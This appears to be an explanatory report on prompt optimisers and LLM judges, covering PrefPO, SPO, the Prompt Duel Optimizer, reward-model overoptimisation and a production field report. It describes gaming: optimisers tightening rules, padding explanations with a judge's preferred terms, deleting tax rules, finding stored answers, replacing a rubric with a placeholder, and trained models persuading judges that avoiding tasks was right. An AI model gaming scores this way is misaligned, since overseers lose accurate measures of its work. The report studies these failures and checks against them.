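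The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals. In each, a researcher was strongly confident and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. Scores from researchers who had not taken part in that researcher's discussion supported the same choice 77% of the time. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, the figure was 83%.

The models scored from about 41% to 60%, with Fable 5 the highest. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so Fable 5 was only just distinguishable from guessing and the others were not. More reasoning helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting, but it did not reliably help the other models. Unlike the models, the researchers could also discuss their disagreements.

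Baig and colleagues point out that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance as judges here, although both were among the best models on general benchmarks for AI agents.

Fable 5 was less accurate on pairs of proposals that answered the same research question, which is particularly relevant to prompt optimisers. Baig and colleagues report that it got 69% of the 74 pairs from different questions right. Its overall score of 60% implies that it got only about a quarter of the 18 same-question pairs right. The rubric told judges not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, yet this drove 42% of the models' written justifications for same-question pairs, compared with 5% for the rest. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the judge's prompt, accuracy on the same-question pairs rose by 17 points.

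An optimiser nearly always compares outputs for the same input, so this weakness could affect it directly. Eighteen pairs are too few to show how common the problem is, and most tasks that people optimise prompts for are easier to judge than research proposals. But the result shows that a judge can apply an irrelevant criterion despite a warning in its rubric.

### Three kinds of error and their effect on the ranking

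An optimiser can tolerate a judge that makes many mistakes, provided the mistakes affect all the candidates equally. Suppose a prompt's outputs are truly right a share $t$ of the time. If the judge passes a share $a$ of the correct outputs and a share $f$ of the wrong ones, the prompt's expected score is

$$S=a\,t+f\,(1-t)$$

Random error is the least harmful kind of judge error. Suppose prompt A's true accuracy is 60% and prompt B's is 55%. If the judge reverses one verdict in ten at random, $a$ is 0.9 and $f$ is 0.1, so A's expected score is 58% and B's is 54%. A still scores higher on average, but the gap has shrunk from 5 points to 4, so the optimiser needs more examples to detect it.

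A constant bias treats both prompts in the same way. Suppose the judge passes 95% of correct outputs and half of the wrong ones, whichever prompt produced them. The scores are then 77% for A and about 75% for B. Both are far too high, but A still wins. When $a$ and $f$ are the same for both prompts, the difference between their scores is

$$S_A-S_B=(a-f)(t_A-t_B)$$

The better of two prompts will still score higher on average as long as the judge passes correct outputs more often than wrong ones. But a very lenient judge makes the gap between their scores small, so chance can easily reverse the ranking on a small selection set.

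In practice, too, a judge can rank attempts better than another judge while scoring them less accurately. On WebShop, a simulated shopping task with graded results, Quinn and colleagues found that their tuned judge ranked attempts slightly better than the general one (rank correlations of 0.41 and 0.37), but the general judge's scores were closer to the true ones by about 0.05 on average.

The third kind of error varies with the candidate. For example, the judge might pass half of B's wrong answers but only a fifth of A's because B's are more polished.

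| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly right | 60% | 55% |
| Right and passed (95% of the right answers) | 57% | 52.25% |
| Wrong but passed | 20% of 40%, or 8% | 50% of 45%, or 22.5% |
| Judge's score | 65% | 74.75% |

The worse prompt now scores almost 10 points higher. A smaller difference in leniency would also reverse the order. If the judge still passes 20% of A's errors, B scores higher than A once the judge passes more than 28% of B's errors.

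More examples make this worse. With 50 separate examples per prompt, A would still come out ahead by luck about one time in seven, but with 1,000, B would win almost every time. The problem would also be hard to spot from the overall agreement figure, because this judge is correct on 82% of the outputs from the two prompts combined.

Length, tone and layout are the most likely sources of such an error, because a prompt can change all of them without making the answers more correct. Trying many prompts also makes an optimiser more likely to find one like B. To check for the problem, the shop can have staff grade outputs from both the seed prompt and the winner, then calculate the judge's false-pass rate for each. If staff grade 40 replies from each prompt, they should find about 16 wrong ones from A, of which the judge passed three, and 18 from B, of which it passed nine. Grading only the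 seed prompt's outputs would miss this, because the polished errors appear only after the prompt has changed.

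## PrefPO and other optimisers that need no reference answers

Reference answers are slow to write for tasks such as replying to complaints, and simpler tasks can lack them too. Wu, Verma and colleagues (2025) note in *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* that companies often need a reasonable prompt for sorting text before anyone has labelled a large dataset. Several groups have therefore built optimisers that work from unlabelled inputs and a description of a good output.

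Their results are harder to trust because the judge that guided the search may also measure the outcome. A prompt that only suits that judge's preferences would then look like an improvement. The gains are more credible if a measure independent of that judge also confirmed them.

### How PrefPO works

PrefPO needs only a seed prompt and some criteria in plain language. Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026), of the company Distyl AI, introduced it in *PrefPO*. One round runs as follows:

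1. The program draws two prompts at random from a pool. If the user supplied only one, a language model first writes a variant of it.
2. The target model produces outputs under both prompts.
3. An LLM judge reads the outputs and the criteria, picks the better side and explains what the other side lacks.
4. The proposer rewrites the losing prompt in light of that explanation, and the program adds the new version to the pool.

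Suppose the shop's criteria require replies to tell customers when to expect their money. Under one prompt, the target model apologises warmly and says the refund is on its way. Under the other, it says the shop issued the refund on Monday and the bank may take five working days. The judge picks the second reply because the first gives no dates. The proposer then adds a rule about dates to the losing prompt, which keeps its warmer tone and may now be the best in the pool.

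The judge is never shown the prompts, so it has to assess them by their outputs. In the experiments, the proposer was the same model as the judge and continued the same conversation, so it had access to the outputs as well as the judge's explanation.

### Three tasks where PrefPO needed labels

Singhal and colleagues tested PrefPO on nine BIG-Bench Hard tasks, with GPT-4o as the target model and GPT-5 as judge and proposer. Each run had 15 rounds and used 50 training examples. The remaining examples, up to 200 per task, were split equally between a selection set and a test set. In the labelled version, the judge also received the correct answer with each output. The table gives test accuracy, averaged over ten runs for PrefPO.

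| Task | GPT-4o, no examples in the prompt | PrefPO without labels | PrefPO with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object Counting | 74.8% | 97.1% | 97.8% |
| Causal Judgment | 72.2% | 76.4% | 76.1% |
| Logical Deduction | 68.8% | 91.5% | 91.7% |
| Sport Understanding | 77.2% | 96.6% | 96.9% |
| Formal Fallacies | 87.2% | 92.9% | 91.9% |
| Translation Errors | 68.8% | 74.9% | 73.5% |
| Movie Recommendations | 73.2% | 77.4% | 85.9% |
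| Geometric Shapes | 64.4% | 80.7% | 91.5% |
| Disambiguation | 54.8% | 67.7% | 81.8% |
| Average | 71.3% | 83.9% | 87.5% |

The labels made almost no difference on the first six tasks, but without them PrefPO scored 8 to 14 points lower on the last three. With labels, its average was about the same as those of MIPROv2 (87.3%) and GEPA (87.0%).

In Disambiguation, the model has to work out whom a pronoun refers to. When the judge, GPT-5, had the correct answers to 50 examples, it picked the more accurate prompt 90% of the time. Without them, it did so 45% of the time, and the average rewrite lowered accuracy by about 5 points. GPT-5 gets only 72% on this task itself, so it could not reliably tell which of two answers was right. But a judge's own score on a task is only a rough guide to how well PrefPO will work there without labels. GPT-5 got 78% on Sport Understanding, where PrefPO did very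 well without them.

The unlabelled version gained 13 points on Disambiguation even though most rewrites there did harm, probably because it still used labels to choose the final prompt. It removed the answers from the training examples, but for BIG-Bench Hard it returned the prompt with the highest accuracy on the selection set, which requires correct answers. One of the two seed prompts also told the model to think step by step, which may have helped. Someone with no labels at all should expect less than the middle column of the table.

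### IFEval-Hard, where programs chose the final prompt

IFEval is a set of 541 writing requests with requirements that code can check, such as a minimum number of sentences or a forbidden word. Singhal and colleagues kept the 148 requests on which GPT-4o failed at least once in twenty attempts and called them IFEval-Hard. Each request is itself the prompt, so PrefPO optimised each one separately. The judge received one output from each of two versions of a request, along with the requirements written in words.

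The PrefPO paper compares PrefPO with TextGrad, which repeatedly revises a single prompt. TextGrad's critic, GPT-5, assessed each output without comparing it with another. Each method had 15 rounds.

Besides the judge, the experiment used IFEval's automatic checks to choose the final prompt. The program ran each version twenty times and applied the checks to the outputs. It returned the first version that passed all twenty times or, if none did, the one with the highest pass rate. TextGrad's prompts went through the same selection. This required no reference answers, but a shop that wants polite and accurate replies has no such automatic checks for them.

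PrefPO's final prompts passed all twenty runs on 82.4% of requests and TextGrad's on 84.5%. The difference is three requests, well within the margin of error of about 6 points on each figure. If the same runs were used both to choose the prompts and to score them, the winner's curse makes both figures slightly too high, since a prompt that succeeds 95% of the time still has a 36% chance of passing twenty runs in a row.

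The judge was much more useful here than on Disambiguation. It picked the better prompt 82% of the time, and the average rewrite raised the pass rate by 14 points. The judge can check for a forbidden word directly in the text, but it has to work out the right reading of a pronoun. The choice of proposer mattered more than that of judge. With GPT-4o in both roles, 68.2% of the final prompts passed all twenty runs. Upgrading only the judge to GPT-5 raised this to 74.3%, and upgrading only the proposer raised it to 79.7%.

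### Prompts that tighten the rules

Many of the winning prompts were stricter than the user's request. One request required at least 50 sentences, but TextGrad's version required exactly 65. Other prompts lowered a 300-word limit to 200 or banned words that the request allowed. Singhal and colleagues call this prompt hacking and treat it as a way of gaming the score. To count the cases, they had GPT-4.1 compare each prompt with the original requirements three times and took the majority verdict.

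| Prompts | Flagged for gaming | Length compared with the original | Passed all twenty runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original requests | 12.8% | 1 | None, by selection |
| PrefPO, told to make minimal changes | 31% | 2.2 times | 75.7% |
| PrefPO | 37.2% | 4.7 times | 82.4% |
| TextGrad | 85.8% | 14.7 times | 84.5% |

No person checked these flags. The three verdicts on a prompt usually agreed, but a judge can make the same mistake three times. The 12.8% for the original requests suggests the judge raised some false alarms. For example, it flagged a request for start-up ideas because of the sentence "Make sure the response is in English", which was not among the listed requirements. Sixteen Distyl AI employees rated a sample of prompts from ten requests, but for readability, level of detail and ease of maintenance. They preferred PrefPO's prompts to TextGrad's (3.5 to 2.6 out of 6), though they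 agreed little with one another.

The gap between PrefPO and TextGrad is too wide to dismiss, but prompt length may explain part of it. GPT-4.1 had to check every line for an unnecessary restriction, and TextGrad's prompts were about three times as long. One request asked for a poem about two people meeting in a coffee shop, with a fixed closing sentence. TextGrad's prompt for it had 4,002 characters and prohibited apostrophes, contractions and accented letters, while PrefPO's had 350 characters. Both prompts passed all twenty runs.

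How much of this behaviour counts as gaming is also debatable. A 200-word text does obey a 300-word limit, and a safety margin is a sensible way to make a model comply every time. The harm comes from what the checks don't measure. If the shop limits replies to 120 words and the optimiser changes this to 40, every reply passes, but customers may no longer learn when their refund will arrive. The checks don't penalise that omission, so the optimiser can still raise the score by tightening the limit.

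Singhal and colleagues hypothesise that PrefPO does this less because it always rewrites the losing prompt, so restrictions have fewer chances to pile up than in a method that keeps revising one text. Telling the proposer to make minimal changes reduced the flags a little further but lowered reliability by almost 7 points.

### Self-Supervised Prompt Optimization and its three questions

PrefPO's judge read up to 50 examples per prompt on BIG-Bench Hard. *Self-Supervised Prompt Optimization* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method, SPO, that uses only three questions and no reference answers. SPO keeps one current best prompt. In each round, the proposer reads that prompt and its outputs and writes a new version. The target model answers the three questions under the new version, and a judge compares the two sets of outputs four times in random order. The winning prompt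 becomes the current best. The search ends after ten rounds and costs about 15 cents.

Xiang and colleagues measured the main results against correct answers on five benchmarks with 150 to 461 test questions each, so these results do not depend on the judge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the prompts, and GPT-4o-mini was both target model and judge. SPO averaged about 67 points, up from 63.8 with the step-by-step prompt it started from. OPRO, which used the correct answers during its search and cost \$4.51, also averaged about 67.

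The gain was largest on Navigate, where the task is to decide whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point. The score there rose from 89.7 to 97.2. On three of the other benchmarks the gain was 2 points or less. Xiang and colleagues also used Navigate to choose three questions per round, so that setting may suit Navigate better than other tasks. When Wu and colleagues reran SPO with Llama 3.3 70B, it scored 87.4% on Navigate, no better than a step-by-step prompt at 87.8%. On their other tasks, SPO sometimes raised scores a lot and sometimes lowered them.

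Xiang and colleagues had no reference answers for writing, role-play and humanities questions, so they used GPT-4o to compare the outputs. It usually chose those from optimised prompts. GPT-4o is a different model from the judge that guided the search, but it comes from the same family and may share that judge's biases, such as favouring longer answers. These results are therefore much weaker evidence than those from the five benchmarks.

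### The Prompt Duel Optimizer

SPO discards a prompt as soon as it loses one comparison, so a single bad verdict can eliminate a good prompt. The Prompt Duel Optimizer keeps a record of wins and losses instead. Wu and colleagues treat the search as a tournament and rank prompts by how many opponents they beat more than half the time:

$$C(i)=\left|\{\,j\neq i:\ \mu(i,j)>\tfrac12\,\}\right|$$

Here $\mu(i,j)$ is the chance that the judge prefers prompt $i$'s output to prompt $j$'s on the same input. With twenty prompts and 25 comparisons per pair, a full tournament would take 4,750 judge calls. The optimiser spends 750 calls over a whole run and directs them at the pairs that matter most:

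1. For each pair, it draws a plausible win rate at random from a Beta distribution based on their record so far. After 3 wins in 4, the draw typically falls between 0.49 and 0.84. After 30 wins in 40, it falls between 0.67 and 0.81.
2. The first contestant is a leading prompt that beats the most opponents in these draws.
3. The second is the strongest challenger in a fresh set of draws, chosen from the prompts that the first has not yet clearly beaten.
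4. The judge compares the two on a batch of inputs, and the program updates their record.

Twice per run, the program drops the ten weakest prompts and has the proposer write ten variations on the leaders.

Wu and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B in every role and measured accuracy on 16 BIG-Bench Hard tasks against the correct answers. Averaged over ten runs, their method beat SPO and the handwritten prompts on 13 of the 16 tasks. On Web of Lies, a set of puzzles about who is telling the truth, it reached 94.2%, compared with 86.1% for the next best method.

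On Geometric Shapes, where PrefPO's unlabelled version also failed, accuracy was 59.8%. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose from the same pool of prompts, accuracy rose by 11 points to 71.2%, so the search had found better prompts than the judge chose. When two prompts led to different answers on this task, Llama picked the right one only 59% of the time, compared with 85% on Web of Lies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 87% and 99% of the time, respectively. *PromptOps* likewise notes that the method's signal depends on the quality of the judging model.

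According to *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), judges without a reference answer, even stronger ones, reward plausibility. Making the judge commit to its own answer before grading cut its false-pass rate from 71.9% to 1.2%. This method suits questions with one right answer better than replies to complaints.

The evidence is less independent for the open-ended questions, which came from MS MARCO, a collection of real web searches. Llama guided the search and also gave the final grades from 1 to 5, although it was given a reference answer when grading. To check for circularity, Wu and colleagues had four models from other companies regrade the outputs of ten prompts from each method. All four still ranked the Prompt Duel Optimizer above SPO, by 0.09 to 0.20 points. Ten volunteers also compared outputs on 20 questions where Llama had scored the two methods differently, and on average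 87% of them agreed with Llama. These checks make it unlikely that the lead comes only from bias in Llama's grading, but the lead is small.

### Splitting a vague goal into requirements

PrefPO's judge did well with specific requirements, which suggests breaking a vague goal into parts before judging. *Evolution without an Oracle* (2025), by Zhao, Yang and colleagues, presents MADE, a system built on this idea. MADE evolves outputs such as programs, texts and charts rather than prompts, but a prompt optimiser could use the same kind of scoring.

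One model turns the request into a list of yes-or-no requirements. "Is this chart good?" might become "Is it a scatter plot?" and "Does it have a title?" A second model produces four solutions. A judge marks each requirement as met or unmet and adds comments, and a solution's score is the share of requirements it meets. The second model then revises the higher-scoring half of the solutions, using the comments. The experiments ran for three rounds, mostly with the small GPT-4.1 Nano writing the solutions and GPT-4o judging them.

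The scores rose sharply, but Zhao and colleagues relied heavily on the judge that had guided the search to measure them. The judge's average grade on BigGen, a test of reasoning and other abilities, rose from 4.28 to 4.90 out of 5. The judge also scored the charts, this time by comparing them with reference images, and their score rose from 46 to 60 out of 100. Zhao and colleagues showed that the judge gives similar scores when it grades the same chart repeatedly, but this doesn't establish that the scores are right. They didn't compare the list of requirements with a single overall grade, so the experiments don't show how much the splitting contributed.

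Their software development test shows a risk of scoring by parts. Over three rounds, the share of requirements met rose from 48.5% to 61.9%, but the share of tasks solved completely fell from 3.6% to 1.8%. The fall may be chance, since it was from two tasks to one out of 55. Still, meeting more requirements did not lead to more completed tasks. If the shop scored replies this way, a reply that met four of five requirements would get 0.8, even if the one it missed was that the refund date must be correct.

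## A production system whose optimiser learned its judge's errors

Most of the evidence so far comes from experiments. Wahi's field report of September 2026, cited earlier for the overlap threshold that rejected good contract extracts, covers several months of running prompt optimisers on contract and compliance reviews in production. In some runs, the optimiser raised the score by exploiting errors in the scoring.

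### The loop and its three scores

In the compliance tests, the target model reads a contract clause and decides whether it breaks a rule. It also quotes the offending text and explains the problem. A human reviewer has already done the same, so each case gets three scores.

| Output | Reference | Scoring rule |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | The reviewer's decision | The two must match |
| Quotation | The text the reviewer flagged | Word overlap of at least 0.50 |
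| Explanation | The reviewer's written reason | An LLM judge decides whether the two mean the same |

In its final form, the loop has six steps:

1. A coordinating agent runs the target model on the training cases and collects the failures.
2. A second model reads the failures and diagnoses their cause.
3. The proposer reads the diagnosis and drafts a small change to the prompt.
4. Code checks the change, for instance to make sure that the prompt still asks for the required output format.
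5. An auditor, which is another language model, reads the change and rejects it if it looks too narrow or unclear.
6. The coordinating agent applies the change, runs the cases again and keeps the new prompt unless the pass rate has fallen.

Wahi added some of these checks after earlier versions had failed, so not every incident happened with all of them in place.

### Adding the judge's vocabulary

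The judge of explanations was supposed to accept any wording with the right meaning, but it gave a lot of weight to particular terms. In one case, the target model and the reviewer agreed that a revenue target did not belong in a services agreement. The model's explanation was that the contractor could not control the outcome, while the reviewer's was that this was the wrong type of contract. The judge failed the model's explanation for lacking a standard phrase.

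The optimiser then changed the prompt so that every explanation opened with a fixed passage full of the judge's preferred terms. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the target model's precision in finding defects did not change.

The same could happen at the online shop if it asked the model for a reason with each category and had a judge compare that reason with the staff's. If the judge tended to pass reasons that mention "primary customer intent", a prompt could raise its score by telling the model to start every reason with those words, even though the messages would still go to the same departments.

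Wahi attributes the whole gain to the added vocabulary. Some of the new passes may still have been deserved, because the judge had been failing correct explanations, and Wahi reports no human grading of the explanations before and after. The number of cases was probably small. The compliance suites have at most 19 cases each, so if the figures come from one suite, 23.1% must be 3 out of 13, and 80.0% must be 4 out of 5, 8 out of 10 or 12 out of 15. The two rates would then cover different numbers of cases.

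It can be hard to tell this kind of gaming from a useful instruction. *Compile as Hypothesis* (2026) describes a GEPA run on financial analysis with GPT-6, in which the proposer copied the scoring criteria from the feedback into the prompt. Removing the copied criteria lowered the held-out score from 0.844 to 0.809, and the paper attributes the difference to gaming. But accuracy also fell, from 68.7% to 61.7%, while the format score stayed perfect. This suggests that they helped the model give right answers, or at least answers in a form that the accuracy measure accepts. In Wahi's case, by contrast, the separate measure of defect-finding did not change.

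### A wrong label and the deleted tax rules

In another incident, the error was in the reference data, and the judge only passed it on:

1. A program turned the reviewers' feedback into labels. If a record lacked a particular piece of text, the program labelled the clause compliant, even when the reviewer's comment described a violation.
2. One agreement lacked tax clauses that were mandatory in its jurisdiction, but the program labelled it compliant.
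3. The target model correctly reported the missing clauses, and the judge followed the label and marked this as a false alarm.
4. The optimiser treated the false alarm as a failure to fix and deleted the tax rules from the prompt.

The target model's outputs matched the labels better with the new prompt, but the prompt no longer included the instruction to check for the tax clauses. Exact-match scoring would also have rewarded this deletion, because the label was wrong.

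Melcer and colleagues found no significant harm from wrong answers in their training data, but their prompts improved mainly through general advice. A compliance prompt, by contrast, contains specific rules, and deleting one can remove information the target model lacks.

Wahi also reports that some runs scored 100% because the model had found stored answers, while clean runs on the same suites scored 35% to 89%.

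All these incidents come from one author's internal systems, which outsiders cannot inspect. Wahi used a single family of models and mostly small suites. Each test was run once, though repeating an unchanged test usually altered the result by no more than one case. The report includes no controlled comparison, such as the same optimiser with a good judge and with a flawed one. It is therefore good evidence that such failures happen in real use, but it cannot show how often.

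### Why an optimiser can find scoring errors

Wahi argues that an optimiser does not average out scoring errors but seeks them out. The argument needs three premises:

1. The score errs systematically, so that it consistently overrates or underrates some kind of output.
2. The optimiser can reach a prompt that exploits this error.
3. Raising the score with that prompt is easier than raising it by improving the work.

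If all three hold, an optimiser that keeps the highest-scoring prompt will tend to keep one that exploits the error. The proposer does not have to target the error, because a prompt that exploits it by accident scores just as high.

Whether the third premise holds depends on the starting point. Genuine improvements become rarer after the first easy ones, as Hu and Tang's runs showed, and exploiting one of the judge's errors may then be the easier way to gain points.

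*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) analyses the argument mathematically. It is a later paper by the same author and reports no new experiments with language models, so it is not independent evidence for the incidents. It does show why the first premise must require more than an inaccurate judge. A judge that adds 0.2 to every output's score gets every score wrong but leaves the ranking unchanged. An error can mislead the search only if it differs between prompts. In the vocabulary incident, the stock terms led the judge to score the new prompt's explanations more generously than the old prompt's.

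A prompt can also exploit an error without changing the outputs much. Wahi imagines a model that gives three equally worthless answers, each a third of the time, and a scorer that wrongly gives full marks to the second. A large change that makes the model give the first answer 70% of the time lowers the average score from 0.33 to 0.15. A small change that raises the second answer's share to 40% increases the score to 0.40. So limiting how far the outputs can change doesn't ensure that the optimiser avoids the error. A limit on edits to the prompt is weaker still, because one added sentence can affect every output.

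More searching can turn a useful score into a harmful one. In another of Wahi's made-up examples, a model can give five different answers. The scorer ranks three of them correctly but gives its highest scores to two poor answers that the model produces only 4% of the time. A program draws several answers and returns the one with the highest score. Wahi's numbers lead to these averages:

| Answers drawn | Average score | True average quality |
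|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The program usually returns a good answer with eight draws, but with a hundred, at least one of the rare poor answers nearly always turns up and gets the top score. An optimiser that tries many prompts, rather than many answers, may find rare exploits in the same way. If the scorer instead overrates a poor answer that the model already gives often, quality falls from the start.

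### The same pattern in reward models

Researchers had studied this problem in model training before prompt optimisers became common. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, which learns from people's choices between answers and then scores new ones. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when a system optimises too hard against such a score.

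Human labels were too expensive for this, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, from which Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models. They then optimised against the smaller models, either by drawing many answers and keeping the best or by reinforcement learning. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. When the program picked the best of many answers, the gold score followed the curve

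$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)$$

Here $d$ measures how far the outputs have moved from the original model's, $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ sets how quickly over-optimisation reduces it. The gold score peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, and more training data also reduced over-optimisation.

Random error alone would not normally produce the fall. If the smaller model's score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and noise both follow bell curves, the expected gold score still rises with the measured score, but more slowly. The ratio between the two rises is the same kind that Hu and Tang used for the real share of a winner's lead. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model may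 learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

Later work suggests that collecting more preference data helps only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\,K\}}$$

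where $M$ is the number of comparisons in the training data and $K$ is a limit on how far the outputs may move. If $K$ is large enough, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by only about 40%.

### Stronger judges and second judges

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (March 2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues tested whether a judge that reasons before it grades is harder to exploit. The experiment again changed models' weights rather than their prompts. They used gpt-oss-120b, a large open model, as the gold judge and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to imitate it. They then trained other models to get high scores from the smaller judges.

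With judges that gave a score directly, nearly all the trained models reached the maximum score, but the gold judge's scores eventually fell. Larger judges delayed this decline, but it happened with judges of every size. With judges that reasoned first, the gold judge's scores kept rising. But Liu and colleagues read more than 100 outputs from one model trained with a reasoning judge and found that it had learned to avoid the tasks and persuade the judge that this was right.

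The same outputs also misled a different judge, GPT-4.1. It grades the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, where this small Llama model scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. On ordinary outputs, a judge that scored directly with the help of rubrics agreed with the gold judge about as well as a reasoning judge did (89.7 and 89.3 out of 100). Despite this high agreement, training against the rubric judge still ended in falling gold scores.

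These results came after hundreds of training steps, so they don't show that a prompt optimiser would find the same strategy. But scores can diverge from human ratings even when the model's weights don't change. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) had GPT-3.5 rewrite 23 personal essays five times and also judge them. The judge's ratings rose well above those of human graders, whose ratings fell in the last round. When the same model graded each essay without seeing the earlier exchange, its ratings stayed close to the human ones. The gap between the judge's ratings and the human ones was smaller with GPT-4.

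Some gains from optimising prompts with one judge carry over to another. Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*, optimised prompts for law exam questions with either a lenient or a strict judge, then had the other judge grade the answers to 2,541 new questions. Across four target models, prompts optimised with the lenient judge gained 3.5 to 12.1 points under the strict one, and prompts optimised with the strict judge gained 1.0 to 5.8 points under the lenient one. This is evidence that the gains did not come from a trick that works on only one judge. But no lawyers graded the answers, and as the GPT-4.1 result shows, two judges can make the same mistake.

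### Which checks helped

Wahi's loop fixes its held-out cases at the start and reads only their overall pass rate. In the largest suite, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. The similar gains suggest that the prompt was not simply overfitted to the training cases, but the held-out gain is only two cases.

Testing on held-out cases can't reveal an error that affects them too. The same judge would probably have rewarded the stock vocabulary on new clauses, and the faulty labelling program could have mislabelled new agreements. Separate human grading of a few held-out outputs would address both problems. Suites with fewer than 20 cases, including every compliance suite, had no held-out set under Wahi's rules.

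Jiang, Keceli and colleagues (2026), in *AskALCF*, used expert labels fixed in advance to improve a system that diagnoses a support chatbot's failures at Argonne National Laboratory in the US. People proposed the changes, so this was not automatic optimisation. The team accepted three changes and rejected nine, and agreement with the experts rose from 35 to 40 of 52 held-out answers. An edit that left the meaning unchanged still altered 9 of 171 diagnoses in one run and 11 in another. Because of this noise, the team accepted a change only if it fixed the cases it targeted and left a set of control cases stable.

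Mechanical checks of format take little compute, and in Wahi's loop the auditor cannot overrule them. They limit the number of edits and examples, reject instructions to use forbidden tools, and confirm that the prompt still specifies the right output. Wahi counts 13 rejections or reversals in about fifty rounds. Six of these were changes that had passed both the mechanical checks and the auditor, but were caught when rerunning the cases showed a lower pass rate, in one case 33.3%, down from 88.9%. Rerunning the cases would not have caught the vocabulary change, because it raised the pass rate.

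The count of 13 slightly overstates how many failures the automatic checks caught, because it includes one that a person caught. In an early prototype that optimised a judge of code quality, the proposer replaced the entire grading rubric with a placeholder. The judge stopped returning ratings, and the scoring program silently recorded a 3 out of 5 each time. Those 3s happened to be closer to the reference ratings than the judge's real ratings were, so the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points and the loop chose the broken prompt. A format check can now reject such a prompt, but at the time only a human audit revealed the problem.

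A person who compares the old and new prompts can also spot changes that raise the score for the wrong reason. Stock phrases in every explanation would look odd, and a reviewer who knows the tax rules would probably notice if they were missing from the new prompt. Reviewing the change takes little effort compared with the rest of the process. In the 100-case run, the models used about 15,000 tokens to diagnose failures, write the change and audit it, and about 45 million to run the cases.

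## Using prompt optimisation to improve the judge itself

If an optimiser can exploit a judge's errors, an obvious response is to improve the judge first. The same software can tune the judge's prompt. The judge becomes the target model, and the metric measures how closely its grades match human grades of the same outputs.

The online shop could have its staff grade 200 replies from 1 to 5. The optimiser would run the judge on some of them, show the proposer where the judge's grades differ from the staff's, and ask for a better rubric. It would keep the rubric that produces the grades closest to the staff's on a selection set.

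### Exact agreement and mean absolute error

Let $h_i$ be the staff's grade for reply $i$ and $g_i$ the judge's. Exact agreement is the share of the $N$ replies on which the two are identical, and mean absolute error is the average distance between them:

$$\text{exact agreement}=\frac{|\{i:\ g_i=h_i\}|}{N}\qquad \text{mean absolute error}=\frac{|g_1-h_1|+\dots+|g_N-h_N|}{N}$$

The top of the first fraction is the number of replies with matching grades. Here are two made-up judges on five replies.

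| Reply | Staff | Lenient judge | Judge that always gives 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Exact agreement | | 0% | 40% |
| Mean absolute error | | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The lenient judge ranks the replies exactly as the staff do, which is what an optimiser needs. The other judge does better on both measures, even though it doesn't distinguish between the replies.

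This is how the prompt with a rubric placeholder won in Wahi's early prototype. The original judge had given mostly 4s and 5s, which were further from the reference grades than the default score of 3.

A judge that always returns the most common verdict scores no higher than zero on a measure that corrects for chance agreement. *AutoRefine* (2026), which tunes judges of code changes, uses Scott's π, a close relative of Cohen's kappa. On its test set, such a judge scored −0.08.

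*AutoRefine* also requires each new reason to fail a change to be paired with a reason to pass one, so that the judge does not drift towards rejecting everything. In one run described in *Learnable Assessment Skills for LLM-based Automated Scoring* (2026), tuning a rubric made the scorer stricter. Answers wrongly given 1 instead of 0 fell from 51 to 9, but those wrongly given 0 instead of 1 rose from 11 to 82.

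### Six rounds on 54 code directories

Wahi later worked for six rounds on a judge that rates directories of source code from 1 to 5. The judge was too lenient with code that looked tidy but would fail in use. For example, it gave a 4 for robustness to a service that never released the memory it used, while a human expert gave the service a 1. In rounds 2 to 5, Wahi tried to correct this by changing the text of the prompt.

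| Round | Change | Exact agreement | Directories matched | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 46.3% | 25 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of each score | 44.4% | 24 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Upper limit on scores for memory leaks | 46.3% | 25 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Instructions to check the code step by step | 44.4% | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Upper limit on scores for a similar leak in user interfaces | 42.6% | 23 | 0.72 |
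| 6 | Reasons before the score | 51.9% | 28 | 0.57 |

None of the four rewrites beat the original rubric on exact agreement. The limits in rounds 3 and 5 could help only with directories that had those defects, which may be one reason they helped so little.

Round 6 kept the rubric's wording but required the judge to write its reasons before its score. A model writes its output in order, so if the score comes first, the reasons can only justify it. Wahi also argues that a judge can ignore advice in a rubric but cannot base its reasons on a score it has not yet written.

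The evidence for this change is weak. With it, the judge graded five more directories correctly than in round 5, but only three more than with the original rubric. Even if the change corrected five grades and introduced no new errors, chance alone would produce such a one-sided result about 6% of the time. Wahi ran each round once and had no held-out directories.

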